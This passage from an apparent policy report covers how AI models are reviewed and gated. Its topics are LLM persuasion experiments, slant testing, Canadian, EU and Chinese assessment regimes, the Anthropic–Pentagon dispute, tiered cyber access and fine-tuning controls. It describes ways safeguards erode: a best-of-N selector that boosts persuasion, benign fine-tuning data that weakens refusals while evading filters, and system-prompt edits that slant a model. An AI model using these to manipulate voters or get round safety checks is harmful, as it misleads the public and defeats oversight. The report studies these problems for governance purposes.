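Both studies measure a chatbot's effect on voters who are already talking to it. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it is unclear whether the results would carry over to a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a machine. A campaign that used such a chatbot would have the same trouble getting people's attention as the influence operations. The provider of a general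 chatbot that people already consult about politics could avoid this problem.

### Post-training and model size

The persuasion experiments also bear on who should be allowed to modify a model. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, is the work a developer does on a model after its initial training on text. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones persuaded better. Across all models, ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points of persuasion. But among models post-trained by their own developers, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

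The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two are presumably the same size, so the gain shows how much post-training can matter. The researchers estimate that a developer would need more than 100 times the computing power of the largest models of the time to gain as much from size alone. Reviews that start only when a model passes a threshold of size or computing power can therefore miss an ordinary update that makes an existing model much more persuasive.

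The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the copy of GPT-4o chose the most promising one. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning Llama models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, a difference that chance could explain.

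The successful method in the study relied on more than a laptop and an open-weight model, so the study does not show that anyone with those two things can build a first-rate propaganda tool. The method left Llama's weights unchanged and added a second model to choose among Llama's replies. The researchers trained that second model through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, so OpenAI could in principle have refused the job. Someone else could train an open-weight model to do the choosing, but would still need many conversations with a record of how far each person's opinion moved. The researchers paid tens of thousands of participants to get theirs. For a small group, this data may be harder to get than the computing power, though a political party or a large website could collect it in the course of its normal work.

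Giving the model personal information about the participant increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point, so limits on personal data would probably do little to reduce persuasion of this kind. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked better, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. A reviewer can therefore test accuracy and persuasion together by giving the model the instructions a campaign would use and checking the claims it makes.

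### Testing a model for slant

A reviewer can test a model for partisan slant by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as requests for an essay defending a Democratic policy and an essay defending the Republican alternative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. An AI grader judged whether each model engaged equally with both requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated 94% of the pairs even-handedly, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader, although it checked the results with other models.

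Equal effort is only one meaning of neutrality. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two December studies, points out that the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions, even when instructed to stay truthful. A chatbot could give both candidates equally long and enthusiastic support and still misinform one side's voters more often, so the reviewer has to decide whether to test for equal effort or equal accuracy.

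A passing score also applies only to the version tested. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. If a few lines of instructions can do this, a deployer can slant a neutral model without fine-tuning it, and the provider's test results will not show what the deployer's users see.

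### Canada's scored questionnaire

Governments have created formal reviews that cover some political risks. Canada's review covers one use of a system at a time. Federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions cover the project's purpose, the algorithm, the data and the effects on people's rights, health and finances, including how long they last and whether the department can reverse them.

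The risk answers can add up to 169 points and the mitigation answers to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. The duties at each level come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in 2025.

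| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

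Suppose a department's risk answers total 90 points, or 53%, which is Level III. If it has 61 mitigation points, just under 80%, the score doesn't change. With one more point for a safeguard, the department deducts 13.5 points and its score falls to 45%, which is Level II. That could remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

Adding everything into one total also lets good data handling offset a serious effect on rights. The questions about effects on people carry at most 52 points, so a system with the worst possible score on all of them and no points elsewhere would reach only 31%, or Level II, though a real system that harmful would almost certainly score on other questions too. When departments do not know the answer to a question, the tool's instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring answer, so an unknown risk is scored as the lowest risk.

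Outside experts provide some protection against a badly completed form. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the answers against the evidence first and to stop if the form needs correcting, because the impact level determines everything else. Departments must publish the final assessment and at least a summary of the expert review, and they must repeat the assessment when they significantly change a system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts better analytical abilities or a new group of clients as significant changes, but not retraining that has little effect on how the system works.

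The assessment covers only a small part of the political risks. It applies to a chatbot that recommends a decision to a benefits officer, but not to one that directs citizens to government websites. The directive excludes national security systems and the armed forces, though the government encourages agencies to follow as much of it as they can. Agencies therefore have the weakest duty to assess the uses most likely to involve surveillance.

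### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also assigns the review to the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most systems the Act lists as high-risk. Banks and insurers must do the same when they use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A public hospital would have to assess a system that ranks emergency patients, but probably not a chatbot that only summarises records.

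The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long. The assessment must also identify the people likely to be affected, the specific harms they might suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer updates the assessment when any of this changes. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, but the article does not require it to wait for approval.

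Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems of this type, according to the National Law Review. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for deployers, and it is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). No deployer has yet had to complete an assessment, so there is no evidence on whether the duty works.

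The article contains no scoring system. A separate Commission method for EU-funded researchers offers one alternative to Canada's total score. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and forbids averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). A severe threat to privacy therefore stays visible even if the system does well on everything else. The drawback is that the reviewer still has to decide, without a formula, whether the whole project is acceptable.

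Article 27 also leaves a gap around elections. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence voters and people are directly exposed to their output. According to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European democracy group EPD, draft Commission guidelines would include a chatbot built to win support for a candidate. But a political party is usually neither a public body nor a provider of public services, so it could deploy such a chatbot, subject to the Act's other duties, without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. The draft also excludes tools that generate campaign material, even though covert campaigns use language models for much the same work. It excludes general chatbots too if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, and EPD wants the Commission to say which safeguards would be enough.

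### China's assessment before launch

China reviews the political content of the model itself. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most general chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company that builds its product on a model already on file can use a simpler local registration.

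*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from 2024, lists 31 risks and explains how to do the assessment. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on a sample of at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

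The limit on refusals prevents a provider from passing by blocking every political question, because the questions the model should answer include some on China's political system and history. This test is more precisely designed than most of the company thresholds for cyberattacks. Officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that they were asking models batches of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that approval took months.

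The list of risks the government wants to prevent includes discrimination, theft of trade secrets and breaches of privacy, which many countries would also want to control. But the first category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image as well as terrorism. An accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 could count as a failure. A high pass rate may therefore mean that a model avoids violent extremism, that it repeats the government's account of history, or both.

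Any government that reviews political content has a version of this problem, because it has an interest in the answers. Independent courts and a free press make abuse easier to expose, but they do not give officials a neutral definition of a biased answer. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology. The order is much weaker than the Chinese rule because it governs only what agencies buy and leaves the public free to use any model, but it still lets the executive decide which political positions count as a defect in a product.

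A state is less likely to suppress dissent if it reviews conduct that it can define without reference to a viewpoint, such as pretending to be thousands of different citizens or giving voters the wrong polling date. The reviewer can then apply the same test to supporters and opponents of the government. This leaves persuasion and slant largely outside the state's review, which is a real drawback if the results of the persuasion experiments also hold in elections. Limiting the review in this way still seems safer, because outside researchers can measure persuasion and slant without any power to block a model.

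### The Pentagon as the user under review

Providers usually decide which customers to trust, and governments supervise the providers. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reversed these roles. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

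In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the later court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the language. The company refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier's products from its systems. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Defense contractors also could not use Claude for Pentagon work.

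The department argues that elected governments and the law should determine how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier with a veto could impose its own policy on matters voters never gave it authority over. The department also feared that Anthropic could alter Claude so that it failed to do something the contract allowed. A department spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

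Anthropic replied that "lawful" was not enough protection. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. The surveillance argument is the stronger reason for a contractual limit, because the law was written when reading that much data required far more people. The military could test reliability itself, and the results may change as models improve.

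Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August 2026 that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude, and Anthropic said it was considering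 further review.

Structured access is attractive because it gives the provider control over the model, but the appeals court treated that control as a danger because a provider could also use it against an army during an operation. A government with enough money can avoid depending on such a provider by demanding its own copy of the weights or by choosing a more accommodating supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within days of Anthropic's refusal. A provider's terms can keep its model out of a surveillance programme, but they can't stop the programme unless competitors insist on similar terms or the legislature turns them into law.

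## How providers vet users and sort them into tiers

If a review ends in restricted release, the provider has to decide who gets the restricted functions. Requests alone are often not enough to judge a user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to repair the code or exploit it. Providers therefore collect evidence about users, and give those with stronger evidence in their favor a model that refuses less.

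### How Trusted Access for Cyber grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and ran classifiers to detect signs of an attack. These measures also obstructed honest security work. People who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles, and researchers who wanted an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

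On 14 April, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could verify themselves and companies could request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Members willing to give further proof that they were defenders could apply for new, higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less security work. It could also analyse compiled programs, so an analyst could check a suspicious file for malware without its source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the first users would be vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. They might not be able to use the model with zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's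 requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) uses two sample requests to show how the tiers differ. The first is for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks which version is installed. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The second request is to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for a verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, builds the attack. The second request includes no proof that the user owns the website. OpenAI relies on what it learned about the customer beforehand and on the customer's promise to attack only systems they have permission to test.

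In August, OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, removes the filters around OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of risky requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Blue. Blue made almost no difference because it lifts the filters but leaves the refusals trained into the model, so customers need Red for this kind of work.

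OpenAI also told individual members to protect their accounts with hardware security keys from 1 September, and gave existing members until 1 October. A hardware key is a small device that stores a login credential and never releases it, so a thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't log in. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not meet the requirement. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the key from the identity check, which the company Persona carries out for OpenAI. The check connects a real person to the account, and the key makes it harder for anyone else, including someone who could not pass the check, to use the account later.

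By the end of November 2026, the Blue tier gave members fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but usually not on GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model that OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI says it is still working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members. Only organisations can now apply for the Red tier, although the August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals. Red members need separate approval to use OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model launched on 5 November to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. They must also send their requests to it from internet addresses on an approved list.

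### Project Glasswing

Anthropic selected the first users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. On 7 April 2026, it offered the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but most other defenders had no way to apply. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with OpenAI's attempt, a week later, to make its tools widely available while keeping attackers out.

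Anthropic kept the list short to give defenders a head start, because it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A few well-chosen organisations can protect many people in that time. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, the repair protects millions of people who never used Mythos. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and finding flaws had become easier than checking, reporting and repairing them.

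On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

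European institutions were among those that complained of being left out. The European Commission still had no access on 28 April, its spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed (ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*, 2026). When the European Parliament examined the model's risks on 6 May, Anthropic did not attend and blamed the short notice, which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying" (Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*). In early June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would get access. The *Financial Times* then reported that ENISA and NATO had received it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

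Banks had a similar complaint. S&P Global noted that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group, and GARP, an association of risk managers, reported that a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said banks of all sizes were concerned about access. Most of the 111 large banks that the European Central Bank supervises were also outside the project. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB official, called this unfortunate in Yellow's *ECB Summons 111 Eurozone Banks Over Claude Mythos Cyber Risks*. He also said that attackers can now use a published patch to work out, within 30 minutes, how to exploit the flaw it fixes. This weakens the argument for a short list, because each patch from a Glasswing partner can help attackers target every bank that has not yet installed it. Banks also run their own software, which no one outside the bank will patch for them.

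The European Commission and ENISA planned to write guidance by the end of 2026 on who should get access to advanced AI for cybersecurity (Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*). The guidance may make the criteria clearer, but it can't by itself require an American company to give a European bank access.

### Anthropic opens applications

On 6 October, Anthropic added Claude Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, an application scheme that had previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. It split the programme into three tiers and moved the members of Project Glasswing into the highest. Anthropic and OpenAI had become more alike since the spring, because Anthropic now accepted open applications and OpenAI had closed its top tier to individuals.

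| Tier | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Individuals: identity, paid plan and hardware key. Organisations: a review of their security work and intended use | Fewer refusals on general models up to GPT-6 Sol, for tasks such as malware analysis and checking repairs |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of their identity, abilities and intended use | Fewer refusals on Astra and GPT-6.2 models; GPT-5.6-Cyber for advanced testing |
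| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, and a login with more than one factor | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet for responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | A record of security testing, background checks and controlled devices | Simulated attacks and exploit development |
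| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and a need that the tier below does not meet; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |

Even the highest tiers have limits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails) and mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI allows work only on systems the member owns or has explicit permission to test. Both companies require separate approval before a member can use the access to serve its own customers. If the vendor behind the hospital chatbot joined Daybreak to test its own software, it could not route the hospital's requests through the less restricted model without that approval.

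Approval for cybersecurity work does not extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in all three tiers, although trusted users can get separate exemptions from the biology classifiers under its scaling policy. In its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI announced a special access programme that would give vetted life-science researchers a less restricted model.

### What each criterion proves

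Providers can consider at least six things about an applicant. None of them shows directly whether the applicant will misuse the model.

| Criterion | Typical evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID, live selfie | A real, named person is answerable for the account | What that person intends |
| Employer | Business registration, company email address, published work | The applicant belongs to an organisation that does security work | Whether this employee is honest |
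| Purpose | Description of the work, permission for each test | The applicant has agreed to limits that the provider can enforce | Whether the description is true |
| Security of the applicant's systems | Hardware keys, controlled devices, short-lived credentials | Outsiders will find it harder to steal the access | Misuse by the applicant |
| Nationality | Passport | Which state counts the applicant as a citizen | Loyalty, employer and intentions |
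| Ownership | Company registers, lists of shareholders | Who can give the company orders | Hidden owners and informal influence |

Providers most want to know a user's purpose, but it is the hardest thing to check because an attacker can easily write a convincing description. A professional record is harder to fake. For Red Team Access, a security company can offer a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public catalogue. A smaller company without such a credit or an equivalent can show at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and evidence of recent work for a client. These requirements would stop most beginners, but an intelligence service could set up a company, wait a year and report a few flaws. Anthropic says that meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval.

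The security criterion addresses a different danger, that an honest member will lose control of their access. It also depends partly on trust, since organisations attest to most of their security measures themselves.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists citizenship in its published requirements for these tiers, though the ID check will usually reveal it. Citizenship is weak evidence of how someone will use a model. It matters more legally, because under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export.

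### Region and ownership

Both companies refuse service in some countries, including China. A Chinese company could get around a rule based on location alone by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and signing up from there. In September 2025, Anthropic closed this gap by changing its terms to bar organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

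A hypothetical software company in Singapore could not buy access to Claude if a Beijing company owned 60% of it. If the Beijing company owned 40%, its stake would be below the numerical limit, but Anthropic could still refuse the software company if the Beijing company controlled it in some other way. A Chinese citizen who works for a British hospital is unaffected, because the rule concerns the customer's ownership, not its employees' nationality.

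Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary may be unable to refuse its parent. It also feared that such companies would use Claude to support the Chinese military or to train rival models by distillation. The rule therefore excludes companies based on what a government could force them to do. This is a reasonable basis for denying access to a model that could help an intelligence service, but it also excludes companies that have done nothing wrong, such as a games studio that wants help with its code.

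Ownership checks work best on customers who give their real names. The distillation that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies went through fraudulent accounts. Identity checks make such accounts more expensive to create. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that fail an identity check or connect from an unsupported location. However, Anthropic applies the check only to certain features.

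### A worked example of screening

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a higher tier and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. These figures are invented.

The check refuses 90 attackers and admits 10. It also refuses 2% of the 99,900 legitimate applicants, or 1,998 people. Only about 4% of the 2,088 people it refuses are malicious, because legitimate applicants outnumber attackers 999 to 1.

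A stricter check might stop 95% of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of everyone else. It would keep out five more attackers and 2,997 more legitimate people, or about 600 for each additional attacker. That may be acceptable for a tier that allows simulated attacks on power grids, but it would be hard to justify for a tier that helps people analyse malware, especially if those refused then leave their systems unprotected.

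Because about 96% of the refused applicants are legitimate, the provider needs a way to correct its mistakes. But a second chance also helps attackers. If all 2,088 apply again and the check's errors are independent of those in the first round, the number of legitimate people refused falls from 1,998 to 40, while the number of attackers with access rises from 10 to 19. Real errors are not independent, since someone whose passport the software cannot read this week will probably fail next week too. An appeal is therefore more useful if a person examines new evidence than if the applicant just repeats the test.

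After the first round, 10 of the 97,912 approved users are attackers, or roughly one in 9,800. They have access to the model that refuses the fewest requests, and the provider has already used the evidence in their applications. Their use of the model provides new evidence, so the provider has to keep monitoring approved accounts, including for signs that a user is reselling access.

OpenAI and Anthropic give no error rates in their descriptions of these schemes. Their real checks could be much better or worse than the invented one.

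### Privacy

Applicants give up some privacy to join. They must show a passport or other government ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. A pseudonymous researcher, or one whose government dislikes security research, may not want to do this. Anthropic says it does not train models on identity data, but applicants still have to trust both the AI company and the company that runs the check.

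The record of what members do with the model may be more sensitive than their ID. A defender's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in a bank's or hospital's systems, so a store of them would be valuable to a thief. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, unless their organisation has an exemption, and normally requires human review of automated safety flags. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but has not yet made this generally available.

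Without any records, the provider would have little chance of finding attackers it had admitted by mistake. It is better to let the customer hold the records, with strict rules about when the provider may look at them, provided that the customer cannot delete them.

### Large companies and independent researchers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The early lists support this concern. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in April, and eight were large American financial companies. Five of the 17 were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. These three sell security products, so early access could also help them against smaller competitors.

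OpenAI says its policy is to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. In April, it wrote that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate more of its decisions. But by November its criteria also included an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. This criterion is subjective and probably favours well-known companies.

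Both providers also try to reach smaller defenders without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which security companies build Mythos into their products. Customers receive suggested repairs or alerts but cannot ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with partners such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare. These arrangements greatly reduce the opportunity for misuse, and a small hospital with nobody to operate a specialised model may prefer them. However, the hospital has to buy from an approved company, which strengthens the position of the companies that already have access. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for security products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

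Providers offer some help for free. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and Anthropic created a $35 million credit fund for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) also began offering open-source projects free regular security scans. These programmes help volunteers who maintain widely used software more than small security companies that have to compete with Cisco.

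Independent researchers have had mixed experiences. One described in AppSec Santa (2026) how Claude blocked some security work in the morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. Another, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, reported passing the ID check and still being refused. OpenAI's support staff said they could not find the cause or pass the case on. Two accounts can't show how common either experience is, but under OpenAI's rules, support staff cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has removed individual members from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

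Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, and gives applicants access to a lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their application. These terms are more generous, but reapplying is different from an appeal, in which someone else reviews the reasons for the refusal. Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, however good their record. An independent tester who needs those tiers has to join or found an organisation, and under Anthropic's rules a new company without a recognised credential has to wait until it has been registered for a year.

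## How providers control fine-tuning

A provider vets customers for access to a model it has already tested, but fine-tuning changes how that model behaves. Some customers use fine-tuning to remove safeguards on purpose. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, called customisation "fundamentally at odds" with the original model's guardrails. Other customers weaken the safeguards by accident, which vetting does not prevent.

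### From upload to private model

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can intervene at each stage. The vendor behind the hospital chatbot might start by uploading discharge letters, each paired with the summary it wants. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. At this point, the provider can turn the customer away or decline to offer the model the customer wants to alter. The provider can see from the examples what the customer wants the model to write, but it can't tell who will read the output.

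The provider then screens the data. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, automatically checks training files for categories of harm such as hate, violence and self-harm. If the content exceeds a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft names the categories and does not charge the customer. Such filters look for openly harmful text, so they can miss a program with a hidden security flaw or a plausible but wrong dosage. Even harmless, correct examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that these are harder to keep out because they evade the filters.

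During training, the provider can stop the job, limit the settings a customer may change, or mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. A provider that tests only the finished model can miss a change that happens partway through training. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data and keeps the last three.

Next, the provider tests the altered model. OpenAI checks it in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. None of the 13 is specifically about insecure code or dishonesty. The tests can also block harmless work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed earlier and then failed with the same settings.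 Someone replied that OpenAI had changed its system to prevent a recurrence.

If the model passes, the customer can start using its private version. Amazon, for example, makes a separate copy of the original model that only the customer can use, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). The provider may not notice if the customer later uses a model trained to summarise letters for another purpose, such as advising patients.

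### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page shows that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January, so a model trained on the last day will normally work for about a week. The published timetable doesn't mention safety as a reason.

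Microsoft offers more, but restricts access to its newest option. Its *reinforcement fine tuning* guide covers a method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores a grader gives them. Customers can use this method on OpenAI's o4-mini, but need an invitation to use it on GPT-5. Microsoft has also extended ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-4o for current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). It also hosts the fine-tuning of several open-weight models.

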